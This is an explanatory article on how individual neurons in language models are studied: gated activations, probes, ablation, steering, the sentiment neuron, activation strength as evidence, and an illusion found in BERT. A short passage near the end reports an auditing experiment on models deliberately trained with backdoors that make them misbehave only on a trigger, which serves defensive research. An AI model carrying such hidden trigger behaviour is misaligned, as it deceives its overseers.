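# Neurons in language models: what activates them and what their activation signals

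## What a neuron in a language model is and how researchers study one

A neuron in a language model is a unit of computation that produces one number, its activation, for every word or piece of a word the model processes. Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 36 layers of 12,288 neurons each, or 442,368 in all. The website *Neuron Persona Library* catalogues every one. Training sets the weights that govern these neurons, and engineers don't assign them tasks, so anyone who wants to know what a particular neuron does has to work it out afterwards.

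Studying individual neurons is attractive because they are parts of the model itself. If a neuron's high activation reliably meant that the text was about chess, for example, an observer could follow some of the model's processing directly. Researchers disagree about how often neurons are this reliable, and the answer depends a good deal on the method used to study them.

### Tokens, the residual stream and the MLP layer

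A language model first splits text into tokens, which can be whole words, punctuation marks or fragments with no meaning of their own. In an example from *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026), a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model then converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is usually thousands long.

These vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. The attention part carries information from earlier tokens to later ones: the vector for "bat" may begin with traces of both the animal and the sport, and lose the animal if "baseball" came earlier. The second part, the MLP (short for multilayer perceptron), works on each token's vector separately. Both parts add to the vector and leave the rest of it standing. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse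 in the Neuron Basis*, write this for layer i as

r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where a is the output of attention and m the output of the MLP. The running sum r is the residual stream. After the last layer the model multiplies r by an output matrix, which yields a score for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

Neurons sit in the middle of the MLP. The layer computes an activation for each neuron, multiplies it by that neuron's own fixed output vector, and sums the results to get the MLP's output, m. The neurons are different from the entries of m, though the two are easily confused. Arora and colleagues searched Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, for the units that make a verb agree with its subject. They needed about a hundredth as many units when they searched among the neurons as when they searched among the entries of m. They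 hypothesize that this is because the nonlinear step of the computation acts on each neuron separately, which makes training more likely to line up meaningful distinctions with single neurons, whereas nothing comparable acts on the entries of m.

### The gated neuron

In the older design, a neuron has one input vector. It multiplies that vector entry by entry with the token's vector, sums the products (the dot product), and passes the sum through a function such as ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero. Most current open models, including the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, use a gated neuron instead. It has two input vectors, w_gate and w_in:

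activation = SiLU(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

Here x is the token's vector as it enters the MLP, a rescaled copy of the residual stream. SiLU, also called Swish, is the function z / (1 + e^(−z)). It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged, maps large negative ones to nearly zero, and never drops below about −0.28. The neuron then multiplies its output vector, w_out, by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream.

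In a simple example with two-entry vectors, x = (1, 2), w_gate = (1, 1), w_in = (0.5, −1) and w_out = (0.2, −0.1).

1. The gate's dot product is 1 + 2 = 3, and SiLU(3) = 2.86.
2. The other dot product is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5.
3. The activation is 2.86 × (−1.5) = −4.29.
4. The neuron adds −4.29 × (0.2, −0.1) = (−0.86, 0.43) to the residual stream.

In a gated neuron, the gate mostly determines how much of w_in · x passes, and w_in · x can have either sign, so large negative activations are ordinary. A ReLU neuron could never produce one. The activation of −4.29 pushed the residual stream in the direction opposite to w_out.

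### The two poles

Suppose now that the first entry of x measures how strongly a token relates to law and the second how strongly it relates to sport. A token related only to law, x = (2, 0), gives the same neuron an activation of +1.76. A token related only to sport, x = (0, 2), gives −3.52. The gate has the same value in both cases, and the sign depends only on w_in. Someone who looked only at high positive activations would conclude that the neuron responds to law and would miss its negative response to sport.

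A neuron's positive and negative activations are its two poles, and in real models the poles can be about as unrelated as in the toy. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) show in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that a strongly positive activation depends mainly on how far x points along w_gate + w_in, and a strongly negative one on how far it points along w_gate − w_in. For the toy neuron, these directions are (1.5, 0) and (0.5, 2). In the models they examined, the two directions are close to perpendicular, so we can infer little about one pole from what drives the other. They therefore count every neuron as two features.

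Even that division can be too coarse. SiLU dips slightly below zero, so a negative gate times a negative w_in · x gives a small positive activation. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, built a tool that sorts a neuron's activations into the four possible combinations of signs. They tried it on a neuron in the final layer of OLMo-7B whose output vector closely matches the token "again". In 67.7% of its activations, the gate was positive and the result negative, typically just before adverbs such as "meanwhile" or "instead". Its largest positive activations, up to 3.48, came when both signs were positive and followed no pattern they could find: one fell on "door", another on the end of "volcanoes". The activations with both signs negative were easy to interpret, because they often fell where "again" was a likely next word, as after "once". But they never exceeded 1.58, so a list of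 the neuron's highest activations would have left them out.

### What drives a neuron and what its activation changes

Two questions about the "again" neuron are easily confused. The first is which texts activate it, and how strongly. The second is how its activation changes the model's prediction. The input vectors determine the answer to the first question and the output vector determines the answer to the second, and the formula doesn't require them to relate to the same subject.

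A description of when a neuron activates can miss what the neuron adds to the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives the example of neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This neuron adds the token "John" both when the model completes a sentence about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it names the author of the fourth Gospel. The two prompts have little in common, but the neuron makes the same contribution to both. An automatic description of when the neuron activates, written by another language model, does not mention John. The neuron's activation is negative in these cases, so it adds its output vector with the sign reversed. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, by the same researchers, calls a neuron a "context-gated steering vector" because its direction is fixed,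 while the context determines how much of that direction it adds and with which sign.

### Tools for the input side

Researchers usually start by asking which input makes a neuron fire most strongly. Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation* traces this question to Dumitru Erhan's 2009 work on image networks. For a language model, researchers run a large text collection through the model, record the neuron's activation on every token, and read the passages where it was highest, called its top-activating examples. Gerstner and Schütze used about 20 million tokens and kept 16 texts for each combination of signs. These examples show what activates the neuron most strongly in that collection, but they miss any triggers the collection lacks and reveal little about the neuron's moderate activations, which may have other causes. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured this on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model,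 by testing how well a neuron's activating passages could be told apart from those of other neurons. Neurons did about as well as the features of a specially trained replacement for the MLP when the passages came from the top of the activation range, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range.

To probe for a concept, researchers label texts as having a property or lacking it, then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the activations of one neuron or many. Keller and Eisenmann describe a probe that told true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy using activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. A result like this shows that a simple classifier can extract the information from the activations, but not that the model uses it.

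A high probe score is weak grounds for naming a single neuron after a concept, because a neuron can carry a usable trace of the concept while activating strongly for something else. Shabalin and Piotrowski showed this by probing for 1,500 two-word phrases, looking for neurons whose activations separated texts with the phrase from texts without it. The mean score was 0.988, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But when they looked up the passage that activated each chosen neuron most, almost none of the neurons were responding to their phrase.

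### Tools for the output side

Vocabulary projection requires no text. Researchers multiply the neuron's output vector by the model's output matrix to get a score for every token. When the activation is positive, the neuron promotes the tokens with the highest scores and suppresses those with the lowest. A negative activation reverses this, so researchers need to know the activation's sign to interpret the scores. Suppose the output matrix in the toy model scored "court" by the first entry and "goal" by the second. Then w_out = (0.2, −0.1) would promote "court" at a positive activation, but an activation of −4.29 would lower the score of "court" by 0.86 and raise that of "goal" by 0.43.

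The method ignores any changes later layers make to the output vector, so it is more reliable late in a network. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, chose middle-to-late layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for their main tests because the residual stream aligns best with the output matrix there. Researchers can project the input vectors in the same way, but the resulting list of tokens is only a hint about when a neuron fires. For example, the weights of the "again" neuron suggested mostly positive activations, but the activations recorded on text were mostly negative.

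Researchers test whether the model depends on a neuron by removing it and comparing the outputs, which is called ablation. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0. Mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over a dataset. Arora and colleagues prefer mean ablation in their main tests because a zero can put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. A large change in the output is good evidence that the neuron mattered for that text, but a small change is harder to interpret because other neurons may have the same effect. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong.

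Steering instead sets the activation to a chosen value or multiplies it. The *Neuron Persona Library* steered Qwen3-8B one neuron at a time, pushing each neuron's activation up and then down and asking the model "Who are you?" Of the 884,736 replies, 34,220 described the model as someone or something other than an AI. Pushing up neuron 271 of layer 7, for example, produced a reply that described the model as a smallpox virus.

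That evidence doesn't justify calling this a smallpox neuron. The pushes were between 0.5 and 1.25 times the typical length of the whole residual-stream vector, almost certainly far more than one neuron among the 12,288 in its layer would add by itself. Steering shows what a neuron's output vector can do to the model, which may be quite different from what the neuron does while the model reads ordinary text. The site also lists as limits that it used a single prompt, that a language model assigned all the labels, and that under strong pushes, regrouping the computations alone changed about a third of replies.

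### One meaning or several

A monosemantic neuron activates on only one kind of input, while a polysemantic neuron activates on several kinds that appear unrelated. A concept-level neuron activates on an idea, such as a person, a language or a tone, regardless of the specific words used to express it.

The first two labels are less clear-cut than they sound. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, point out that the choice of label can depend on what one counts as a single concept. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, describes a neuron for the Titanic that also activates weakly on other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Whether these form one theme or several is a matter of taste, and the label can also depend on how far below the strongest activations one looks.

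Polysemantic neurons led many researchers to superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. This led them to study a different unit, the feature. To find features, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite a model's activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The SAE can approximately rebuild the original activations from this list. Its features come from that extra training and often blend many neurons, whereas a neuron is a part the model itself computes with.

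### How a label can be wrong

A neuron labelled "chess" can fail to match its label in two ways. It may fire on text that has nothing to do with chess, or it may not fire on text that is about chess. Suppose a collection of text has 2,000 tokens in passages about chess, and the neuron fires on 400 of them and on 100 tokens elsewhere. The label's precision, the share of firings that fit it, is 400 out of 500, or 80%. Its recall, the share of chess tokens on which the neuron fires, is 400 out of 2,000, or 20%. A firing is therefore decent evidence that the text is about chess, but because the neuron misses most chess tokens, the lack of a firing is almost no evidence against it.

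Both figures depend on how high an activation must be to count as firing. A stricter cut-off usually removes stray firings but misses more of the concept. It may be better for explaining the model's behaviour, since Tigges and colleagues found that neurons in a Qwen model exert most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Someone using the neuron to detect chess has more reason to worry about the chess text it misses.

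Top-activating examples cannot show that a neuron stays silent on some texts that fit its description, because the neuron fired on every passage in the list. To find such failures, researchers have to start from texts chosen for the concept. To test a proposed trigger, Avrahamy and colleagues have a language model write 40 texts that fit the description and 40 that do not. The description passes if the neuron's average peak activation is significantly higher on the first set. This test rejects descriptions that have nothing to do with the neuron. But it compares averages, so a description could still pass if the neuron fired strongly on half of the matching texts and did not fire on the other half.

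## The sentiment neuron and what the strength of an activation says

In April 2017 OpenAI announced that a language model trained only on product reviews had developed a single unit that tracked whether a review was favourable. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) described in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* how they found the unit, tested it as a classifier and overrode it to change what the model wrote. They also plotted its values, both weak and strong, across a whole set of film reviews, so the case is a good starting point for asking what a particular strength of activation implies.

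### A unit that tracked the tone of a review

The model was a recurrent network, not a transformer. It read text one byte at a time (roughly one character in English) and kept a list of 4,096 numbers, called units, which it updated at every byte and used to predict the next byte. While an MLP neuron computes a fresh activation at every token, a recurrent unit starts from its previous value and adjusts it, so it can hold a running estimate of something about the whole text.

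The model trained on 82 million Amazon reviews, about 38 billion bytes of text. It went through them once, which took a month on four graphics processors. Its only training task was to predict the next byte, and the reviews had no labels marking them as good or bad.

To see what the model had learned, the researchers ran labelled reviews through it, kept the 4,096 values it held after the last byte, mapped each to the range from −1 to 1, and trained a simple classifier to predict the label from them. They trained it with an L1 penalty, which grows with the total size of the classifier's weights and so pushes the weights of unhelpful units to zero. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the classifier used surprisingly few units, which led the team to one that predicted sentiment very well by itself.

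A histogram of this unit's final values on IMDB film reviews had two humps, one for negative reviews and one for positive, with a clear gap between them. A single cut-off on the unit's value classified 92.30% of test reviews correctly, and using all 4,096 units raised this only to 92.88%. A strong classifier built on word sequences scored 91.87%, and the best system of the time scored 94.09%.

The unit's value also followed the sentiment within a review. Words such as "best" and "horrendous" shifted it sharply. In a sentence complaining that most of something "got lost in the film", it fell after "lost" and fell further at the end of the sentence. A count of good and bad words would not have changed at the end, because "in the film" carries no sentiment.

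Radford and colleagues then had the model write reviews while they held the unit at 1 or −1 at every step. At 1, the model produced lines like "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it wrote about broken products and wasted money. The negative reviews sometimes contained positive sentences, which the researchers suggest might reflect the training data, where five-star reviews outnumbered one-star reviews by more than five to one. They present a table of random samples rather than a measured success rate, but the clear change in tone shows that the unit influenced the model's writing as well as correlating with the labels.

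The model tracked sentiment because a reviewer's opinion helps predict the words to come, but it is less clear why it put sentiment in a single unit. The researchers point to the LSTM, the type of recurrent network they used. Its gates multiply each unit separately, which may encourage training to align a concept with one unit. Arora and colleagues later offered much the same explanation for MLP neurons.

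### How much the other units knew

The small gap between 92.30% and 92.88% led Radford and colleagues to suggest that almost all of the model's information about sentiment was in this one unit's activation. But the gap would be just as small if the other units duplicated that information, since a classifier gains little from redundant inputs. Distinguishing these possibilities requires removing the sentiment unit and testing how well a classifier does with the remaining units.

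Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, did this with the original model's weights. On IMDB, their classifier scored 92.28% with all units, 91.46% with the sentiment unit alone and 91.77% with every unit except that one. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of single sentences from film reviews, deleting the unit made almost no difference (91.87% against 91.76%), while using it alone lowered the score by about three points. They also trained 1,000 classifiers on the Treebank, each with 100 randomly chosen units, and most of these scored higher than the sentiment unit alone. Sentiment could therefore be read from units throughout the model, though the sentiment unit was the most compact source.

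These deletions removed the unit from the classifier's inputs but not from the language model, so they don't show whether the model could still write a consistently angry review without the unit. The 2017 experiment is better evidence on that question because it overwrote a value the model was using. But it shows only that the unit can affect the output, not that the model needs it.

Donnelly and Roegiest also found that adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence in the Treebank cut the accuracy of a classifier using all units' final values from 91.76% to 52.17%, little better than guessing. Adding "Terrible" cut it to 72.16%. On the longer IMDB reviews, accuracy held up with one extra word but not with ten. Averaging each unit's values over the whole text, instead of taking the last ones, nearly removed the problem. With "Wonderful" added, accuracy on the Treebank was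 then 89.13%. Because the classifier used every unit, these results don't measure the sentiment unit alone, but they show that a strong final value can reflect the last word more than the review. OpenAI had also warned that the model did worse on long documents and on text unlike reviews.

### From strength to probability

What an activation implies depends greatly on how rare the concept is. The two humps that make the sentiment unit look like an excellent gauge come from the IMDB test set, in which half the reviews are positive and half are negative. Most of the concepts researchers look for in neurons are much rarer.

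A hypothetical neuron responds to a concept that is present in 1% of tokens. When the concept is present, the neuron's activations follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 1. When it is absent, they follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and the same standard deviation. The two curves barely overlap, so a randomly chosen token with the concept will have a higher activation than a randomly chosen token without it 99.8% of the time.

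Bayes' rule gives the chance that the concept is present at a given activation a. The odds beforehand are 1 to 99. We multiply them by how much likelier the activation is with the concept than without it:

e^(−(a − 4)²/2) / e^(−a²/2) = e^(4a − 8)

Each additional unit of activation therefore multiplies the odds by e^4, or about 55.

| Activation | How much likelier with the concept | Chance of the concept if 1% of tokens have it | Chance if 50% have it |
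|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 time | 1% | 50% |
| 3 | 55 times | 36% | 98% |
| 4 | 2,981 times | 97% | over 99.9% |

An activation of 2 leaves the chance that the concept is present at 1%, where it started, even though it is higher than about 98% of the activations the neuron produces when the concept is absent. Tokens without the concept are 99 times as common, and they also produce 99 times as many activations near 2. At 4, the activation is nearly conclusive evidence that the concept is present. On a balanced test set like IMDB, an activation of 3 would already be nearly conclusive.

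An activation of *exactly* 3 is weaker evidence of the concept than an activation of *at least* 3. Among 100,000 tokens, 1,000 have the concept, and 841 of those reach 3, as do about 134 of the other 99,000. A cut-off at 3 therefore has a precision of 86%, even though only 36% of tokens with an activation of 3 have the concept. The cut-off's precision is higher because it also counts the tokens well above 3, which are almost all genuine. Reporting a single precision figure for a neuron hides this difference.

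Real neurons show a similar gradient. Tigges and colleagues found that the stronger an activation was, the more precisely they could describe it, and descriptions based on a neuron's strongest activations often fail for its moderate ones.

Even a strong activation can be ambiguous if the neuron is polysemantic. Suppose a second, unrelated concept, also present in 1% of tokens, drives the same neuron to an average of 4. An activation of 4 now gives only a 49% chance that the original concept is present, and higher activations don't help because both concepts produce them equally often. If the second concept drove the neuron to 8 instead, an activation of 4 would indicate the original concept and 8 the second. A neuron with several meanings could therefore still be readable if each one produced activations in a separate range.

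### Concepts in different ranges of one neuron

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, argue that this often happens. They use "neuron" to mean one entry of the vector a layer passes on, which in a transformer is an entry of the residual stream, not an MLP neuron. They studied four models, including GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B, on texts sorted into classes such as news topics, emotions and types of encyclopedia article.

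Different classes share many of their most active units. In GPT-2, more than 60% of the units in the top 30% by activation for positive film reviews were also in the top 30% for negative ones. But a unit's activations for each class usually formed something close to a bell curve, and in the highest-ranked units the curves for different classes had different centres and limited overlap. The curves overlapped more in middle-ranked units and most in the lowest-ranked ones. In GPT-2, the classes also overlapped substantially in early layers and began to separate around layers 5 and 6.

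The passages at different strengths fit this picture fairly well. Unit 1525 of the Llama model is mainly a technology unit. The articles near the centre of its range for technology news are about microprocessors. Those near the top are closer to business, with a story about subscription plans for Wi-Fi, and one near the bottom is about a gene that produced marathon-running animals. This suggests that a higher activation can mean the text is closer to a neighbouring subject, rather than a clearer example of the same one. The clearest examples are in the middle of the range, so someone who read only the top passages would get a slightly wrong idea of the unit.

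To test whether the ranges affect the model's predictions, Haider and colleagues tried to make it fail at recognising one class without impairing its recognition of the others. For each unit, they computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its activations on the target class, and set the activation to zero only when it fell between μ − 2.5σ and μ + 2.5σ. If the activations are normally distributed, this range contains almost 99% of those on the target class. They compared the result with setting the same units to zero on every text. In both cases they intervened on many units in the second-to-last layer at once, half of them in GPT-2 and 30% in Llama.

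| Model and texts | Target class, whole units zeroed | Other classes, whole units zeroed | Target class, range zeroed | Other classes, range zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news topics | −87 | −16 | −85 | −6 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia articles | −81 | −15 | −78 | −2 |
| Llama, news topics | −93 | −66 | −94 | −48 |
| Llama, encyclopedia articles | −99 | −91 | −99 | −66 |

The numbers are changes in accuracy in percentage points. In GPT-2, the narrower intervention lowered accuracy on the target class nearly as much as full zeroing did, and lowered it much less on the other classes. But on news topics, it reduced the model's confidence in the correct answer for other classes more than full zeroing did (22 points versus 16).

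Zeroing only a range of activations also harmed general language ability less. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, was about 7.0 for the unmodified Llama model, 12.8 after whole units for a news topic were zeroed, and 8.0 after only a range of their activations was zeroed.

In Llama, though, the narrower intervention was still far from precise. Erasing one news topic lowered scores on the others by 48 points, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each topic has its own range. The width of the ranges probably explains much of this, because a range built to contain nearly all of a concept's activations may also contain many other activations. In the imaginary neuron above, the range would run from 1.5 to 6.5. It would include 99% of the tokens with the concept and about 7% of those without it, but the latter are so much more common that only 13% of the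 tokens in the range would have the concept.

Haider and colleagues also tried softer interventions. One reduces each activation by an amount that depends on its distance from the class average. It raised perplexity by only 0.4 to 0.6 and harmed the other classes less than zeroing did.

These results may not carry over to MLP neurons. The gate of an MLP neuron keeps many of its activations close to zero and lets a few grow large, so a bell curve describes them much less naturally. If a neuron fires strongly for reasons unrelated to the concept more often than a bell curve predicts, a strong activation is weaker evidence than in the example. The comparison also covers only a handful of labelled classes. A unit's activations for two news topics can fall in well-separated ranges, while its activations for kinds of text that weren't tested, such as recipes, computer code and legal contracts,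 can fall anywhere.

### Measuring the separation

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to separate concepts. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving a separation score to every neuron (again, an entry of a layer's hidden state) and every SAE feature. They used Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and a version of DeepSeek-R1.

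The score compares a unit's activation curves for k concepts, f₁ to f_k. First they average the curves into one mixed curve M. Then they compute

JSD = H(M) − (H(f₁) + … + H(f_k)) / k

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If all the concepts give the same curve, the mixture is no more spread out than its parts and JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero. If the curves never overlap, it reaches its maximum, log₂ k. The score is the square root of JSD divided by the square root of that maximum, so it runs from 0 to 1. They then average it over all the units in a layer.

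Entries of Gemma's hidden state averaged between 0.31 and 0.41, depending on the set of concepts. For news topics they averaged 0.37, compared with 0.65 for an SAE with about 16,000 features and 0.71 for one with about 65,000. The SAE features did better on all five sets of texts, though the improvement on emotions was modest, from 0.32 to 0.45 at best.

Some of the gap may come from the definition of the score. A unit gets a 1 whenever all of its activations belong to a single concept. SAE features are zero most of the time, so they are much more likely to meet this condition than hidden-state entries, which are almost never exactly zero. An average over a whole layer also includes many units unrelated to the concepts tested, so a few ordinary units could separate the concepts very well even if the average for ordinary units is low.

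The score also treats all concepts as equally common. The imaginary neuron from the example would score about 0.96, well above any of these averages, yet an activation of 2 would mean only a 1% chance that its concept was present. A high score means a neuron separates its concept well, but we can't convert the score into a probability without knowing how common the concept is.

Fereidouni and colleagues use the same curves to improve on the fixed range. Their method estimates the probability π that each activation came from the target concept, then multiplies the activation by 1 − π. This almost eliminates activations typical only of the target and partly reduces those that several concepts share. They measured how much more accuracy the target concept lost than the others did. On news topics in Gemma's own hidden state, the difference was 35 points, compared with 8 for zeroing a range and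 10 for zeroing whole units. Perplexity rose by 0.4, compared with 1.0 and 16.9 respectively. With the larger SAE, the difference in accuracy loss reached 60 points.

Across models and datasets, higher separation scores correlated with more selective partial interventions of this kind (a correlation of 0.77). This is decent evidence that the position of an activation within a unit's range carries information the model uses. The intervention calculates π as in the example, except that it gives every concept the same prior probability. For the imaginary neuron at an activation of 3, π would be 98% and the intervention would remove nearly all of the activation, even though the true probability is 36% when the concept has a frequency of 1%. Equal priors do little harm on a dataset with a few classes of similar size, but on ordinary text, where the target concept is usually absent, they would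 cause the intervention to suppress many activations unrelated to the concept.

### Neurons as detectors of harmful text

These questions have practical consequences for detecting harmful text. In November 2026 Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested whether MLP neurons (the usual meaning of "neuron" in a transformer) in open-weight models could detect such text without any training on labelled examples.

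They chose the neurons using information that already existed or required no labels: the passages that activated each neuron most, an automatically written description of it, and a readout of its output vector from a tool called the J-lens. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search then used this material to find neurons relevant to the type of harm. The procedure considers both what makes a neuron fire and what it contributes to the output, which should help exclude neurons that activate on a subject only incidentally.

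The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search or similarity search. Beating keyword search is less surprising, since a keyword list misses text that avoids the listed words, while a concept-level neuron may still detect it. Beating similarity search is more impressive because that method also looks past exact wording. Classifiers trained on labelled examples usually did better than the neurons. Similarly, the sentiment unit was remarkably good for a single number, but a classifier trained with labels on a hundred random units could usually beat it.

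Neurons are therefore most attractive as detectors when there are not yet enough labelled examples to train one. An operator still has to choose a cut-off for acting on the detector, and harmful text is often much rarer than 1%. If the imaginary neuron's concept appeared in one token in 10,000, an activation of 4 would mean a 23% chance that the concept was present, instead of 97%. At an activation of 5 the chance would be 94%, but only 16% of the tokens with the concept would reach that level. The same arithmetic applies to neurons that researchers have linked to hallucination.

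If a passage is scored by the neuron's highest activation anywhere in it, longer passages are more likely to produce false alarms, because every extra token is another chance for one. If tokens were independent, about half of all 500-token passages without the concept would contain at least one token above a cut-off of 3, and under 2% would contain one above a cut-off of 4. Neighbouring tokens in real text are related, so the actual figures would differ, but a cut-off that works for single tokens can still be much too low for documents.

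Shone and Dunlap also steered the models with neurons' output vectors, which changed behaviour about as well as trained steering methods did. The 2017 researchers had overwritten a unit's value, but this method uses the neuron only for its direction in the residual stream, so even a neuron that detects a concept poorly could steer well.

A further experiment compared every neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original model. Researchers had deliberately trained hidden behaviours into the finetuned models, such as backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. The comparison helped an auditor find these behaviours from the weights. A detector that relies on strong activations could miss them if the trigger never appeared.

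## A BERT neuron whose meaning changed with the dataset

The researchers who found the sentiment unit could check it against labelled reviews. Most neurons have no such labels, so researchers often infer a neuron's meaning from the examples that activate it most. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that this method can suggest a clear meaning for a neuron on one dataset and a different, equally clear meaning on another.

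BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018, and people use it mostly to represent text rather than write it. It places a special marker at the start of each input, and the final layer's vector for that marker, which has 768 numbers, often serves as a summary of the whole sentence. In this study a "neuron" is one of those 768 numbers. It is an entry in a layer's output vector, like the units Haider and colleagues studied, rather than an MLP neuron. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (Vijayakumar, 2023), a survey of feed-forward (MLP) layers, nevertheless discusses the study.

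### Three readings of neuron 221

The Quora questions that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meanings of songs. One was "What is the meaning behind the song 'Angel' by Eric Clapton?" and others concerned Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. From this list alone, a reader would probably conclude that the neuron responds to song titles or to this way of phrasing a question.

The model was the same for all three datasets. In Wikipedia passages, the sentences that activated the neuron most opened with a date and reported an event, such as a British pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940 or the band Queen signing a record contract in 2010. In novels, they described characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

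### What the annotators saw

To find out whether neuron 221 was unusual, Bolukbasi and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences through BERT from four collections: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and novels. They then made lists of ten sentences, each list from a single collection. They chose the sentences in three ways, including taking those that most activated a randomly chosen neuron and picking sentences at random.

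The remaining lists held the sentences that scored highest along a random direction, which is a randomly weighted sum of all 768 numbers in the vector. If the vector had only two numbers, a neuron would be one of them, while a random direction might be 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second.

Two annotators looked at each list for a pattern, meaning a subject, wording or form that at least three sentences shared. They knew which collection the sentences came from but not how the researchers had chosen them.

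| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sample | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed | Sentences fitting the pattern, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activation of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% | 6.80 |
| Highest score along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% | 6.89 |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% | 5.05 |

The researchers also merged each neuron's patterns that meant the same thing across the four collections, leaving an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Some of these may come from a single list, since annotators could report more than one pattern per list, but the annotations often changed dramatically from one collection to another.

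### Why the random directions matter most

The gap between 80% for neurons and 14% for random sentences shows that the annotators weren't simply imagining most of the patterns. But random directions produced patterns just as often, and those patterns covered just as many sentences. There are endlessly many such directions, and nobody would argue that each represents a concept. A coherent list of top sentences is therefore no evidence that a neuron is a special unit of meaning.

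The random-direction result is a bigger problem for single-neuron readings than the changing meaning of neuron 221, because almost any other mixture of the 768 numbers might have worked equally well. Researchers could respond to the changing meaning by calling the neuron polysemantic and trying to collect its meanings.

The sample was small, though, so results like these would not be very surprising even if neurons produced patterns nearly 20 percentage points more often than random directions. More sensitive measurements have since shown a slight advantage for the real coordinates. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) matched single coordinates of one model with single coordinates of another. The average correlation was 0.27, compared with 0.25 after a random rotation had turned each coordinate into a mixture. The best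 rotation they found gave a much higher correlation than either.

The result may also not apply to MLP neurons, because the entries of BERT's final vector don't go through the nonlinear step described earlier, which is applied to each neuron separately. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at earlier layers only informally.

### Where the patterns come from

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the collections, because each covers a narrow slice of English. BERT's vectors for sentences from the four collections form separate clusters, and a simple classifier can tell with high accuracy which collection a sentence came from. The top Quora questions and the top sentences from novels therefore lie in different regions of the space and needn't share a subject.

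This explains why the lists differ, but not why each list contains a pattern. To explain the patterns, the researchers point to the way BERT places similar sentences near each other. The sentences farthest along any direction in that space will probably come from the same cluster, so they may have a lot in common even if the direction doesn't represent any of the features they share.

To test this, they measured how similar a list's top sentences were to one another, and how similar each was to its nearest neighbours in the full 768-number space. The two sets of similarities overlapped more for lists with a pattern (an average score of 0.026) than for lists without one (0.010). The difference is statistically clear across the four collections combined, but in only two of them individually. Both scores are very low on a scale that runs to 1. Clustering probably contributes to the patterns,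 but the test doesn't show that it accounts for most of them.

Unusual sentences contribute to the illusion. On Quora, the 1% of questions farthest from the rest filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists. One question, about a slang word in a Dr. Dre song, was in 56 of these lists. Neuron 221's questions about songs look rather similar to this one, so its apparent meaning on Quora may come partly from such outliers. But outliers can't fully explain the illusion, because it persisted when the researchers left out the farthest 10% of questions.

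The last cause is the annotators, one of whom reported 0.56 patterns per list and another 1.6. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a language model built mainly for Tamil, describes a later way to check for this. Eight Claude agents labelled neurons from the passages that activated them most strongly, without knowing that some were fakes assembled from the passages of several different neurons. The agents found no function in any of the 96 fakes. This is good evidence that they weren't inventing patterns, but they could still find a function in a random direction, because its top sentences often do share something.

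### Concepts that hold in one collection or in all

BERT's vectors can still contain directions with a stable meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a concept such as mathematics could appear in them:

- A **global concept** has a direction that works everywhere. From any starting point, moving along it leads to more and more sentences about mathematics.
- A **dataset-level concept** has a direction that works only in the region where one collection lies. It might sort Quora questions by how mathematical they are and do nothing of the kind for novels.
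- A **local concept** is only a cluster. Sentences about mathematics lie close together, but no direction leads steadily towards more of them.

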